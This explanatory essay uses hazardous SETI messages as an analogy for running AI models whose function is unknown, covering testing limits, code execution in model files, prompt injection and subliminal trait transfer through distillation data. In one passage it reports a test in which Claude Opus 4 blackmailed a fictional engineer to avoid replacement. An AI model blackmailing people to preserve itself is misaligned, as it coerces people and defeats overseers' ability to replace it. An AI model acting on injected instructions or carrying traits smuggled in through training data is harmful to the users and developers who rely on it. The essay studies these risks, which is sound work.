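# Hazardous alien messages and what they teach about deploying capabilities of unknown function

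## The problem of a message that can be built or run

The search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) is the branch of astronomy that looks for signs of technology beyond Earth, chiefly by scanning the sky for radio and laser signals that nature would not produce. For nearly as long as the search has existed, people have worried that a signal might contain something its receivers could build or run before they understood it. In the standard scenario, a radio telescope picks up a repeating signal, and astronomers decode the first part as the description of a simple computer. The second, far longer part is a program for that computer, too big and too strange for anyone to read through. The signal also promises some benefit from running the program. *Interstellar Communication. IX. Message Decontamination Is Impossible* (Hippke and Learned, 2018) imagines a message that begins "We are friends.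 The galactic library is attached." According to the message, the library is an artificial intelligence (AI) that will learn its readers' language and answer their questions, and instructions for starting it follow. A hazardous message is one that could cause serious harm when people read it, build from it or run it. Nobody can tell beforehand whether they have received a hazardous message or a library.

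No one has received such a message, or any other message from extraterrestrials. Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011), in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, reported that nearly fifty years of listening had found no artificial signal from space. The SETI@home project, which used volunteers' home computers to analyse radio-telescope data, logged 12 billion momentary blips. According to EarthSky, its team has narrowed these to 100 that deserve a second look, and co-founder David Anderson does not expect any of them to come from aliens. The debate is therefore a thought experiment, but developers of AI systems already face its central decision, whether to operate something before knowing what it does.

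### From *A for Andromeda* to *Pluribus*

The scenario comes from *A for Andromeda*, a seven-episode serial that the BBC broadcast in 1961. John Elliot wrote it from a storyline by the astronomer Fred Hoyle, according to its entry in the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction. *Static Connection* (Nicoll, 2018), a review of the two men's novel based on the serial, summarizes the plot. A new British radio telescope picks up a message in three parts: the design of a very powerful computer, a program for it, and data for the program to use. The astronomer Fleming objects, but the government builds the machine on an isolated military base in Scotland and locks the only copy of the design in a vault. The computer, which plans to replace humanity, first questions its hosts about their world. It then gives them instructions for making living things, the last of which is Andromeda, a woman it completely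 controls. It also supplies a salve that speeds healing and an interceptor missile that clears hostile Soviet craft from orbit, after which no British government will give the machine up.

Ten years later, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky recommended the same device as a good way to communicate. According to Oberhaus (2019), in *Hitting the Books*, a delegate at a 1971 Soviet–American conference on extraterrestrial intelligence at Byurakan proposed sending other civilisations a drawing of a cat. Minsky answered that one could send the cat itself: "we can transmit computers". He cited *A for Andromeda* as his example. A picture may arrive distorted if the receivers' world bends light differently, whereas the logic of a computer survives the journey, and a program could also talk with its hosts and learn their language. Hoyle had written the device as a trap, but the receivers would see much the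 same kind of signal in either case. The Cosmic Call transmission of 2003 carried the software of a prize-winning chatbot named Ella towards a star in Cassiopeia, where it is due in 2036. It included no primer in the software's programming language, so Oberhaus doubts that anyone there could get it to work.

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the hostile version its modern form in his book *Mind Children* (1988). Turchin summarises the scenario in *The Global Catastrophic Risks of Finding Extraterrestrial AI Message During SETI*. People download an intelligent program from space, and it offers them new opportunities. Once it has fooled them, it makes millions of copies of itself, destroys its owners, and uses their planet's resources to transmit its offspring to the next victims. Turchin likens this to the digger wasp.

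By March 2005 the internet entrepreneur Brad Templeton had asked in *Can we run an Alien AI?*, a post on his weblog Brad Ideas, whether we would dare run a signal that turned out to be a computer architecture and an undecipherably complex program. He saw that the program's intelligence would make it both tempting and dangerous, because a program able to solve humanity's problems is probably smarter than humanity and would have its own goals. He contrasted it with the machine in Carl Sagan's novel *Contact*, a means of transport with no mind, which people build despite worrying that it may be a weapon. He guessed that a debate over running an alien AI would probably end in a refusal.

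The technical literature is small. *The Ultimate Hacker* (Carrigan 2004), followed by a longer paper in 2006, proposed that scientists decontaminate SETI signals by removing or disabling whatever is harmful and keeping the rest. Turchin argued that harmful messages may outnumber harmless ones, because messages that lead their recipients to retransmit them will spread. Hippke and Learned held that nobody can decontaminate a complex message with certainty or confine an alien AI forever. They still urged people to read any message that arrives, because they judged the risk very small and the possible benefit very large.

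The Apple television series *Pluribus* has recently revived the subject. In it, astronomers detect a repeating 78-second signal that encodes an RNA virus. Scientists make the virus, it escapes, and it joins all but 13 people on Earth in a single mind. For *Pluribus and the Alien Trojan Horse*, Cooper (2026) asked Michael Garrett whether anyone should worry. Garrett directs the Jodrell Bank Centre for Astrophysics and is leading a revision of the rules SETI scientists have agreed to follow after a detection. "I think the concern is legitimate," he replied in January 2026. This is an informed opinion rather than a measurement of the risk, and Garrett limited it to signals that are modulated and strong enough at Earth for astronomers to recover what they carry. A pure tone contains no information, so it gives its receivers nothing to build.

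### Listening and transmitting

Most public argument about alien contact concerns transmitting messages rather than receiving them. Transmitting, also known as active SETI or METI (messaging extraterrestrial intelligence), means sending signals in the hope that someone will notice them, as Frank Drake and Carl Sagan did from the Arecibo dish in Puerto Rico in 1974. Critics fear that it advertises Earth to civilisations that may be hostile. SETI in the strict sense only listens, which sounds safe. Even an essay in Nautilus that argues an alien AI could be more dangerous than hostile biological aliens treats this as a reason for caution about transmitting.

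Transmitting can do harm only if somebody out there hears the message, decides to respond and acts. Even from a civilisation 50 light years away, which Baum and colleagues count as close, an answer would take at least a century from the original transmission to arrive. Listening can do harm as soon as people on Earth follow instructions they have already received. Turchin concludes that listening is more dangerous, because its harm could be immediate and because a signal can come from much further away than a fleet. That ranking is doubtful because it assumes that somebody is sending programs, and Turchin concedes that the conditions for such an attack are not very likely to occur together. Seth Shostak, a prominent SETI astronomer, told Turchin that he knew of the risk and did not consider it serious.

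The difference in control is easier to accept. Nobody can recall a transmission, but people who receive a program can choose not to run it. Andrew Siemion, an astronomer in the SETI group at Berkeley, told Gizmodo that the group's current searches look for signals and make no attempt to decode them. People would have to do a good deal of deliberate work to get from detecting a signal to running a program.

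### Operating a thing without understanding it

Turchin describes a hazardous message with five components: a beacon to attract attention, an introduction to the senders' language, a bait, the blueprint of a simple computer, and the code. The bait gives receivers a reason to build or run the rest. It might be an offer of medical and energy technology, an offer of power over rival receivers, a warning about an enemy they must join an alliance to resist, or an invitation to connect to a galactic network. Anyone who can receive radio knows what transistors and resistors are, so the senders can teach their symbols by showing photographs of components beside them, then use the symbols to draw a circuit. The receivers don't need to build the circuit, since they can simulate it in software on an ordinary computer.

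If this works, the receivers have learned how to run the program. They have learned nothing about what it does. An artifact, meaning anything people receive or produce that can be built or run, has an unknown function when they can operate it before they can answer three questions about it:

- What can it do? This is its capability, measured under the conditions that bring out its best performance.
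- What does it tend to do when it is free to choose? This is its propensity.
- What did its makers make it for?

Early in the history of the subject, the computer scientist McCarthy (1971) distinguished intelligence from motivation. In *Possible Forms of Intelligence*, he argued that the mechanisms of intelligence are mostly objective. To play good chess, "a human being or a machine or a Martian" has to search through moves and break the position into parts. He thought motivation could vary far more. Creatures that are equally good at physics could have very different motives. He described a very intelligent creature built like a dog, which solves problems as they come up and otherwise lies down. Another might live for curiosity, and a third might want to convert as much of the universe as possible into its own substance.

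Suppose a laboratory runs a received program of one gigabyte on a machine with no outside connections. The program is roughly the size of a desktop operating system, based on a figure in Centauri Dreams' *The Ultimate SETI Signal* (2006). After a month, it converses in English and has designed an excellent battery.

The battery shows that the program can design batteries, which puts a lower bound on its capability but no upper bound. If the program has not designed a pathogen, it may be unable to, it may lack memory, it may be holding back, or nobody may have asked in the right way. The month is even weaker evidence of the program's propensities. McCarthy's dog, his explorer and his expansionist would all have reason to answer questions politely while confined to a box with one text channel, the dog because a problem had come up and the expansionist because it wanted to get out.

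The laboratory still has only the senders' word for the program's purpose. One would expect a good battery from a friendly library, but also from competent bait. Fiction includes both cases, with Andromeda's missile working perfectly as bait and the baffling machine in *Contact* turning out to be harmless transport. Even an honest statement of purpose would not establish what the program tends to do. Turchin imagines a research program, sent out innocently to gather results, that changes over successive copies until all it does is spread.

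### How a model acquires abilities that nobody specified

These questions make sense even for a machine whose makers work in an office in California, though they would be odd for most software. McCarthy's paper describes an example of the older way of building software, a program for the board game kalah that beat every human player its makers could find. The first kalah programs had been worse than people, and McCarthy could name the two changes that made the difference. He credited tests for whether a player's lead was already unbeatable, and a rule that the program could stop examining replies to a move once it found one that refuted it. The makers knew which lines of code the program's strength came from, though they still became better players by watching it.

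Nobody writes the abilities of a modern AI model in this way. A language model consists of a fairly short program and an enormous list of numbers, its parameters. Engineers write the program, and a training procedure finds the numbers. At the start they are random. The procedure feeds the model a stretch of text, say "The French for *bread* is", and the model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. The procedure then compares this with the word that really followed. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability *p* that the model gave to the right word:

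loss = −log *p*

With natural logarithms, a model that gave "pain" a probability of 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6, and one that gave it 0.5 has a loss of about 0.7. The training procedure then uses calculus to find which direction to change each parameter to lower the loss, and moves each one slightly in its direction. It repeats this over a huge amount of text.

Nothing in the training procedure is specific to French. The parameters come to encode some French because doing so helps them predict French sentences. The same is true of arithmetic, chess notation, computer code and the tone of a threatening letter, as far as the text contains them. The engineers trained the model for low loss, and it acquired these abilities because they lower the loss. The engineers can print out every parameter, but they still have to run tests to learn whether the model can translate a contract or find a flaw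 in a bank's software.

Developers usually add a second stage, in which the model attempts tasks, people or programs score the attempts, and the procedure adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, an article adapted from *Mind Children*, sketched something similar for household robots, because he thought no programmer could foresee every situation in a home. His robot registers "good" as success and "bad" as trouble, and avoids whatever has tended to precede trouble. If it vacuums a room while people are using it, a few cries of "bad!" might train it to stop until conditions change, "for instance at a different time of day or when the room was empty". The scolding fits both lessons, though the owner meant only one. The robot's behaviour will show which one it learned the first time people use the room at a different hour.

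Tests of such a model's capabilities have the same limit as tests of the alien program. Passing a test shows only a minimum level of capability, and how high that minimum is depends on how hard the testers tried. The makers also have to observe the model to learn its propensities. Cooper recounts that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, found in tests that Claude Opus 4 would blackmail a fictional engineer over a supposed affair to avoid being replaced. Anthropic had to stage this scenario to discover the behavior, and the result does not show how often the model would do anything similar in ordinary use.

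Unlike with an alien message, people know what a commercial model is for, because its makers advertise it. This knowledge helps less than one would hope, because the training procedure set the model's parameters using text and scores that imperfectly represent the makers' intention. Moravec expected a further gap between purpose and use, predicting that many successful applications of general-purpose robots would surprise their builders.

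### What the two cases share, and where they differ

An alien program and a trained model are similar enough to be worth comparing, despite their obvious differences. People can run either one without understanding it, and both are too large for anyone to check by reading. Both can also produce things so valuable that people would lose a lot by stopping.

| | Received alien program | Trained AI model |
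|---|---|---|
| Makers | Unknown and out of reach | Known, and answerable to questions and to law |
| How it came about | Unknown | A training process that the makers ran and can record |
| Raw material | Unknown | Largely human writing, images and code |
| Changing it | Receivers can alter the code, without knowing how the senders arrived at it | Makers can retrain it, or train variants to compare |
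| Copying it | Open to anyone who has the message | Open to anyone who has the parameters |
| Predecessors | None | Earlier models with a record of tests and use |

Knowing who made a model removes the worst of the third question, because users of a company's chatbot don't have to wonder whether it was built to seize the solar system. Someone who downloads a model from a stranger has less of this assurance, and is in some respects in the same position as an astronomer who receives a message from an unknown sender. Training on human data helps in another way, since testers share a language with the model and can guess what to look for. But the same data also contains all the ways people lie, and models can pick up other human behavior from it, such as blackmail.

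The two cases differ less in copying than they might seem to. According to Edge's *Interstellar Viruses*, people would immediately make many copies of a digital organism from space, and laboratories around the world would try to decode it and end up compiling it "intentionally or inadvertently". In both cases, copies help testers, who can put the same question to a thousand identical systems under a thousand conditions, but they also make a dangerous system harder to withdraw.

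Retraining is probably the most important difference between a model and an alien program. The receivers of an alien program can accept it, reject it, or alter it without knowing what their changes will do. If the makers of a model dislike what they find, they can change the data or the scoring, train again, and compare the two results to see what the change did. They then have to find out what the new model can do.

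## When reading a message amounts to running a program

People who receive an alien program can decline to run it, provided they can study it without running it. They can certainly study a picture or a page of text this way. Other messages are easy to run unknowingly while reading them, and much of the technical argument about hazardous messages concerns whether a computer could do this by accident.

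### Data and instructions

A computer stores everything as numbers, and nothing in a number marks it as data or as an instruction. The eight bits 01000011, for example, stand for 67. A word processor displays them as the letter C, and an image viewer may show them as a dark grey dot. A 32-bit Intel processor that executes them as an instruction adds one to a number it is holding.

Whether a message is data or instructions therefore depends on what the reader does with the bits. A message is data for a particular reader if the reader's own rules determine what happens next, whatever the message contains. The viewer, for example, colours one dot and moves on to the next. If the contents select what the reader does, the message is a set of instructions. Messages can be ranked roughly by how much of the reader's behaviour their contents control.

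| Item | What the reader does with it | What the contents control |
|---|---|---|
| Picture | Displays it | The brightness of each dot |
| Text | Interprets it | What the reader learns, and may come to believe |
| Blueprint | Builds from it | Which object comes to exist |
| Program | Carries out its steps | Anything the machine and its connections allow |
| Program that learns | Carries out its steps while they change | The same, in ways that also depend on what the program meets later |

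The same item can fall at different points on this scale for different readers. Hippke and Learned describe a practice message that an astronomer published in 2017, a string of 1,902,341 bits. That number is the product of the primes 7, 359 and 757, which suggests seven pictures, each 359 dots by 757. Anyone can print these and study them on paper, where any harm would have to come from their meaning. Mathematicians, however, usually write formulas in TeX, a typesetting system that is also a complete programming language, able to express any computation. A computer that typesets a formula sent in TeX is therefore running the sender's program, although a person can read the source on paper as clumsy text.

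### Carrigan's infected signal

Richard Carrigan, a particle physicist at Fermilab, feared that computers would run an alien program before anyone knew there was one. SETI@home was sending recordings from the Arecibo telescope to volunteers' computers, which numbered in the millions according to the SETI League's *Computer Security Expert Rejects Hacker Hypothesis* (2005). Sample's *Scientists, be on guard ... ET might be a malicious hacker* (2005) reports that Carrigan believed this put all the computers on the planet at risk. He proposed a quarantine like the one for the first Moon rocks in 1969. Scientists would keep a signal's bits away from any machine that might execute them and "denature" the signal before passing it on. SC Media's *ET could hack internet* quotes him as wanting these measures in place before any real signal arrived.

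Carrigan knew the standard objection, that the peculiar logic and code of human computers form an "impenetrable firewall", and his first paper suggested ways to test it. Critics still raised it. Turchin reports that programmers objected that computers keep data and programs in separate regions of memory, and that nobody could guess the structure of a human programming language from outside. In *A Science-Fiction Movie-Plot Threat*, the security expert Schneier called Carrigan's idea the most bizarre such threat to date.

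The objection about memory is weaker than it sounds, because hackers routinely bypass that separation. The objection about guessing is much stronger, and Marcus Leech, a former security area director of the Internet Engineering Task Force, tried to quantify it.

### Leech's calculation

Leech's *Testing the SETI-Hacker Hypothesis* starts from the buffer overrun, a common flaw in human software. A program stores incoming data in a block of memory called a buffer. Nearby, in an area called the stack, it keeps a return address, the place in memory where the processor should continue after the current subroutine. If the programmer forgot to check the length of the input, an overlong input spills out of the buffer and overwrites that address. An attacker can put code in the input and replace the return address with the code's location, so that the processor runs the input as a program.

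Attackers on Earth prepare by studying the target program, or by probing it and watching how it responds. Senders many light years away can do neither. Leech assumes, in their favor, that they correctly guess that humans use binary logic, eight-bit bytes and 32-bit addresses, and that astronomers track the transmission perfectly and record every bit. The senders still have to guess two other things.

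One is the layout of the stack, for which Leech supposes 10⁸ possibilities. The other is the address to write. He allows 64 places where the stack might begin, each uncertain by about ten million addresses, which makes roughly 10⁹. The chance that a single attempt succeeds is then

1 / (10⁸ × 10⁹) = 10⁻¹⁷

Each attempt takes at least 256 bytes. At Carrigan's assumed transmission rate, about 10 kilobytes a second, sending all of them would take

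10¹⁷ × 256 bytes ÷ 10⁴ bytes per second ≈ 2.6 × 10¹⁵ seconds

or about 80 million years. With luck the right attempt comes sooner, on average after half that time. Leech's own range for the size of an attempt runs up to 4,096 bytes, which would raise the total to about 1.3 billion years.

All this only gets the processor to jump to the right place. The senders also need working code there, in the instruction set of a processor they have never seen. Leech allows 400 bytes for code that wrecks the machine and another 400 for code that spreads to other machines. He puts the number of possible 800-byte sequences at 10²⁰⁰⁰ and supposes that 10⁹ of them would work. The chance per attempt falls to

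10⁻¹⁷ × 10⁹ / 10²⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰⁸

Leech's powers of ten are wrong. A byte has 256 possible values, so there are 256⁴⁰⁰ sequences of 400 bytes, which is about 10⁹⁶³, not the 10⁹⁸⁰ he gives. For 800 bytes the number is about 10¹⁹²⁷, and the final chance is about 10⁻¹⁹³⁵. He overstated the odds against the senders by a factor of 10⁷³, but the error makes no difference, because they would still face the 80 million years even if they knew the right 800 bytes in advance.

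Alien senders could improve on random bytes by sending only well-formed programs for the kinds of machine they thought likely, though no one can calculate how much this would help. They would still have to guess the codes that one company assigned to its processor's operations, which are arbitrary enough to be very hard to guess. To spread, the program would also have to use the right network protocols, and Leech lists eleven alternatives that humans developed and mostly abandoned. One reader of Centauri Dreams concluded that if a signal did infect a computer, that would be strong evidence that the signal came from Earth.

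*Scientists say space aliens could hack our planet* (Shostak, 2018) argues that distance similarly limits what aliens can know about our computers. Aliens more than 40 light years away cannot know that humans have personal computers, and those more than 80 light years away cannot know about computers at all. These figures overstate what the senders of a message could know, because the message also needs time to arrive. A signal that reached Earth in 2018 from 40 light years away left in 1978, when its senders could see only the Earth of 1938.

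Shostak also points out that SETI receivers average the signals they pick up over seconds or minutes, which he had earlier compared to a microbe filter. At 10 kilobytes a second, averaging over one second blends about 80,000 bits into a single reading and destroys the content. This is a good reason not to worry about the search itself, but it stops helping after a detection, because astronomers would then want equipment that recovers the content.

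So Carrigan was almost certainly wrong about accidental infection. But in his second paper he also raised the possibility of a message that persuades people to build something.

### When the receivers build the interpreter

Leech's senders have to guess because nobody on Earth is helping them. In Turchin's scenario, the receivers do the work that the senders cannot. The scenario includes a beacon, a language lesson, bait, a blueprint and code, but Turchin regards only the code as strictly necessary. The other parts are there so that people recognise the code as a program, know what to run it on, and want to run it.

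The bait is plain text that works on human beings, so the senders can write any of the four baits Turchin describes without knowing how our computers lay out memory. They do need a fair idea of what a technological species hopes for and fears, but that is probably easier to guess. Turchin calls all four baits cons, but concedes that any of them might be sincere.

Teaching the receivers a programming language is not especially hard either. McConnell (2021), in *All Your Base Are Belong To Us!*, shows how a message could do it with worked sums. Suppose that it contains these lines:

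1 ? 1 = 2
1 ? 2 = 3
2 ? 2 = 4

Readers soon see that the unknown symbol means addition. Similar examples can establish the rest of arithmetic, then comparisons, then branching ("if this is true, do that"), reading and writing memory, and defining reusable functions. The receivers can then write an interpreter, a program that carries out the alien code step by step on an ordinary computer. CosmicOS, an existing language of this kind, uses only four basic symbols. The senders could also describe the machine itself, since a simple universal computer, which can run any program given enough time and memory, needs only a few dozen logic elements. Turchin suggests that the first code to run might be a loader that sets up a faster machine for the rest.

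None of Leech's improbabilities apply to this route, because the receivers choose a memory layout, addresses and an instruction set that fit the program. At the same 10 kilobytes a second, a one-gigabyte program arrives in 28 hours.

A program in a message would not by itself be a sign of bad intent. McConnell gives the example of a well-known photograph of the Earth, which takes up 27 megabytes uncompressed, 12.9 megabytes when compressed without losing detail, and about 0.4 megabytes when heavily compressed with some loss of detail. Anyone transmitting across light years would want savings like these. But compressed data looks like random noise to a receiver who doesn't know how to unpack it, so the obvious solution is to include a program that does. McConnell would be surprised if a message contained no programs at all. Programs are also a good way to explain things. He estimates that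 a working simulation of the 1,000 most significant objects in the senders' planetary system would fit into 100 kilobytes.

Hippke and Learned warn that unpacking a large message takes billions of steps, far too many to do by hand, so a computer has to execute alien code before anyone can see what the message contains. Even a message that looks like a collection of photographs can therefore be a program. Hippke and Learned advise humanity to put no code in its own transmissions and to send plain text, pictures and music in simple formats.

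Reading such a message does mean running alien code, but the risk depends on the interpreter. If the receivers write one that offers only arithmetic and memory, a program running in it can produce numbers and use up time. It has no instruction for erasing a disk or opening a network connection. Unless the interpreter has a flaw, any harm would have to come through people who act on the numbers or later give the program more capabilities, which is a problem of isolation. A reader commenting on McConnell's essay suggested a more cautious approach, decoding only the uncompressed parts.

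### Model files and prompts

Opening a downloaded AI model can run a stranger's code, even though the model's parameters are just a long list of numbers. Some widely used file formats store those numbers along with directions for rebuilding the software objects that held them. The directions can include calls to any function on the computer, and the software that loads the file carries them out. Someone who meant only to look at the model may therefore run a program with full access to the machine before giving the model any input.

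Newer model file formats solve this problem by storing only the numbers, with their names and dimensions, so the loading software has nothing to execute. The numbers still determine what the model does once someone runs it, though, and unwanted behaviour could be hidden in them that inspection may or may not find.

Text is harder to make safe. A language model receives its developer's instructions, its user's request and any document it is working on as one sequence of text. If a user asks it to summarise a web page that contains an instruction to do something else, the model may follow that instruction, whereas a human reader would treat it as part of the page's content. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and it becomes more serious as developers allow models to send messages, spend money and change files.

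The programmers who answered Carrigan relied on two barriers. Computers store instructions separately from data, and an attacker would have to guess an obscure code. Prompt injection gets past both, because a language model has no separate region for instructions and is designed to follow ordinary English. Developers label the source of each piece of text and train models to give some sources priority. This makes failures less frequent, but because the model learns these priorities from training, it can fail to apply them to wording that the training did not cover.

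### Training data that carries a trait

Training is a form of reading too, and it changes the reader. Developers often train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, a practice known as distillation. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can acquire a teacher's traits from outputs that have nothing to do with those traits. They named the effect subliminal learning, and *Nature* published their paper in 2026. The design, as van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, describe it, goes as follows:

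1. Researchers give a model a trait, either through an instruction such as "You love owls" or through extra training. This is the teacher.
2. They have the teacher produce something unrelated, for example continuations of lists of random numbers.
3. They throw out every answer that refers to the trait or breaks the required format.
4. They train a fresh copy of the original model on what remains, and train a control copy on lists from a model without the trait.
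5. They ask both copies neutral questions, such as which animal they like best.

The effect can be large. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) told a teacher based on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to love cats. The original model named cats in 2.0% of its answers, while students trained on the teacher's numbers named them in an average of 67.7% over six runs, which varied considerably. Cloud and colleagues also used computer code and written reasoning instead of numbers, and passed on misalignment, a tendency towards harmful behaviour, as well as animal preferences.

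People who check the training data are unlikely to notice anything. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's lists from ordinary ones. Given one list of each kind, it would correctly pick the panda-loving teacher's about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Part of the explanation is mathematical. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, restate: if the student and teacher share a starting point, one sufficiently small training step on any output of the teacher moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's. The simplest case shows why. Let the teacher's parameters differ from the shared starting point by a small amount *d*. The two models' outputs on some input then differ by about *Jd*, where the matrix *J* records how the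 output responds to each parameter. If training reduces the squared difference between the outputs, the student's first step is

*s* = *η* *J*ᵀ*Jd*

where *η* is a positive number that sets the step's size. To see whether this step points towards the teacher, multiply it by *d*:

*s* · *d* = *η* |*Jd*|² ≥ 0

The result is never negative, whatever the input is about. Numbers can work as well as essays about cats, provided the teacher's change affects its numbers at all. If the student starts from different parameters, the difference between the outputs is no longer *Jd*, so the guarantee no longer holds.

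The theorem doesn't quite cover the cat experiment, where the teacher has the same parameters as the student and differs only in its instruction. Blank and colleagues found that the instruction works much like adding a fixed set of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activity, and that the student learns to add nearly the same vector. When they cancelled the vector as the teacher wrote its lists, the students picked up almost nothing.

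They also tested how closely related the student and teacher models have to be. Students from another family, OLMo, named cats 1.5% of the time before training on the Qwen teacher's numbers and 1.7% after. Even within the Qwen2.5 family, the rates for students of four other sizes changed by between -3.7 and +0.7 percentage points.

Later work has confirmed the effect but found it erratic. Van der Weijden and colleagues reproduced it in Qwen and, more weakly, in Google's Gemma. One Qwen student named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. A third model, Ministral, showed almost no effect, and some Qwen students became less likely to name their teacher's favourite animal. A student may also acquire a different trait from its teacher's. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how much each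 of 30 possible answers gained in probability, and in 678 of 900 comparisons some other answer gained more than the teacher's own. For instance, a teacher that favoured emerald could raise the probability of green more than that of emerald.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most sceptical account. LoRA is a training method that leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was strongest with add-ons of intermediate size and vanished when they trained all the parameters. The effect also depended on context. At one setting, a student named wolves in 50.4% of answers when the questions came with the same standard introduction as the training data, and in 12.9% without it. Blank and colleagues also got no transfer in any of three models when they trained all the parameters.

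These results make it doubtful that traits pass easily between models in every kind of training, but they don't settle the question. Cloud and colleagues saw their most consistent effects in OpenAI's models, using a training service whose methods the company does not disclose. That service is no longer available for those models, so nobody outside the company can check whether it used LoRA. Calling the effect an "artifact" also makes it sound slightly less worrying than it is, since it happens under a very common way of adapting models.

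An alien sender has no copy of any model on Earth, so it could not pass on a preference through numbers in this way, for much the same reason that Leech's hackers could not find the right address. But when AI developers train a student model on the outputs of another model with the same base, the student may pick up a trait even if they delete every mention of it from those outputs. On present evidence, starting the student from a different base model would prevent this.

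## Who sent it, and why it reached us

Someone who receives a program from an unknown star knows almost nothing about its author, except that something transmitted it strongly enough and for long enough to reach Earth while people were listening. Turchin thinks this alone is bad news, because programs that make their victims retransmit them should account for many of the signals in the sky.

### Turchin's selection argument

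The argument has four steps:

1. An artificial intelligence can take the form of a program small enough to transmit between stars.
2. Other civilizations exist, near enough to send such a program but too far away to travel here.
3. A civilization that has fallen to such a program broadcasts about ten million times as much as a healthy one.
4. A signal that reaches Earth therefore has a good chance of coming from an infected civilization.

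The premise about size has held up well. In an earlier version of the paper, *Risks of downloading alien AI via SETI search*, Turchin guessed that a self-improving program might need only hundreds of kilobytes. Today's AI models are far larger, but one with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would take only a little over three years to send at the 10 kilobytes a second that Carrigan assumed. That is a short time for a sender who works on a scale of millions of years.

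Turchin gets the figure of ten million by comparing budgets. Humanity spends less than a million dollars a year on transmitting to the stars, which he puts at one hundred-millionth of its resources. He doubts that more advanced civilizations would spend a much larger share. A program that exists to copy itself would spend most of its resources on transmitting, and even a tenth would be ten million times the human share. The earlier version gave a multiplier of one million because it started from what people spend on listening.

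Let *f* be the fraction of civilizations that are infected, and let *k* be the number of signals an infected civilization sends for each one from a healthy civilization. The infected share of all signals is then

*fk* / (*fk* + 1 − *f*)

If *f* is 10⁻⁷ and *k* is 10⁷, then *fk* is 1 and the share is 1 / (2 − 10⁻⁷), or about one half. One infected civilization in ten million would then account for about half of all signals. With the earlier multiplier of a million, the share falls to 9 percent. If only one civilization in a billion is infected, the share is 1 percent even with the larger multiplier.

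The formula may understate the advantage of being loud. Kipping (2025), in *The Eschatian Hypothesis*, points out that the first examples astronomers find tend to be unusual. The first confirmed planets outside the solar system orbit a pulsar, the remnant of an exploded star, but only eight of the 6,052 planets confirmed by December 2025 do. A transmitter's detection range grows as the square root of its power, so the volume of space in which it is detectable grows as the power to the 3/2. An infected civilization that put ten million times the usual power into one beacon would be detectable throughout about 32 billion times the usual volume. If one civilization in 32 billion did this, a signal we detected would be as likely to come from an infected civilization as from an ordinary one.

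However, Kipping predicts only that the first civilization people detect will be loud, and hostility is one of several possible reasons for that. He suggests that it may be unstable or dying, and notes that the brightest thing humanity could do now is fight a global nuclear war. Turchin's arithmetic leaves out healthy civilizations that broadcast as hard as infected ones, whether from kindness, missionary zeal or despair. If one civilization in 100,000 did this, a hundred times as many as are infected, the infected share would drop from one half to about 1 percent.

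Turchin can answer that infection spreads even if enthusiasm doesn't. One civilization has to start the process only once, because every victim then becomes a transmitter. If civilizations are typically 100 million light years apart and the first appeared five billion years ago, there has been time for 50 rounds of copying. But each round needs a new victim that has radio telescopes and computers and does not yet have powerful AI of its own, a stage that Turchin thinks may last only a few decades. The signal has to keep running until a civilization reaches that stage, and he accepts that the wait slows the spread.

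### Probes that could arrive first

An attacker that can send a machine has much less reason to send a message. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) works out how a civilization could send self-copying probes to other galaxies. Fixed magnetic launchers, such as coilguns, would accelerate the probes, so a probe would need to carry fuel only for braking. Even so, to stop a 30-gram payload from 80 percent of light speed, a fusion rocket would have to set out with a mass of about 13.6 tonnes. From 99 percent, it would need 1.3 billion tonnes. Probes that fast would have to brake with antimatter, or carry no braking rocket and let the expansion of the universe slow them on the way to the most distant galaxies.

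Six hours of the Sun's output would supply enough energy to send fusion probes to every galaxy they could reach. Armstrong and Sandberg ran the calculation backwards and found that probes travelling at half the speed of light could have reached the Milky Way from about 2.6 million galaxies if they had set out two billion years ago. They regard their assumptions about intergalactic dust and rocket efficiency as the weakest. Ten times as much coarse dust as they assumed would make it hard for probes to get beyond the nearest galaxies.

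The faster the probes travel, the less space is left for Turchin's attack. If a civilization starts broadcasting and launching probes at the same moment, its signals fill a sphere that grows at the speed of light, and its probes fill a smaller sphere inside it. If the probes travel at speed *v* and light at speed *c*, the fraction of the larger sphere's volume that the signals have reached but the probes have not is 1 − (*v*/*c*)³, ignoring the expansion of the universe.

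| Speed of the probes | Share of the sphere with signals but no probes |
|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 87.5% |
| 80% | 48.8% |
| 90% | 27.1% |
| 99% | 3.0% |

One online essay on the risk gives 28.1 percent for probes at 90 percent of light speed, which is an error of subtraction.

Turchin concedes that travel near the speed of light would make the attack useless. He complains that this objection would make every kind of SETI useless too, because the aliens would arrive together with the news of them. That conclusion may be true. *Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) lists reasons why expansion might be slower, including the energy required, damage from gas and dust, and the time that probes need to speed up, slow down and copy themselves, but it also assumes that travel near the speed of light is possible.

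"Useless" is too strong in any case. From a source 100 million light years away, probes at 99 percent of light speed arrive a million years after the signal, and planets they have not yet conquered can receive it during that time. A civilization could also use both methods, though readers of Turchin's earlier version argued over whether it would. A broadcast might capture some planets before the probes arrive, but it works only where the inhabitants have the right technology, whereas a probe can use any lump of rock. The broadcast would also warn everyone else that the senders were hostile.

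### The quiet sky

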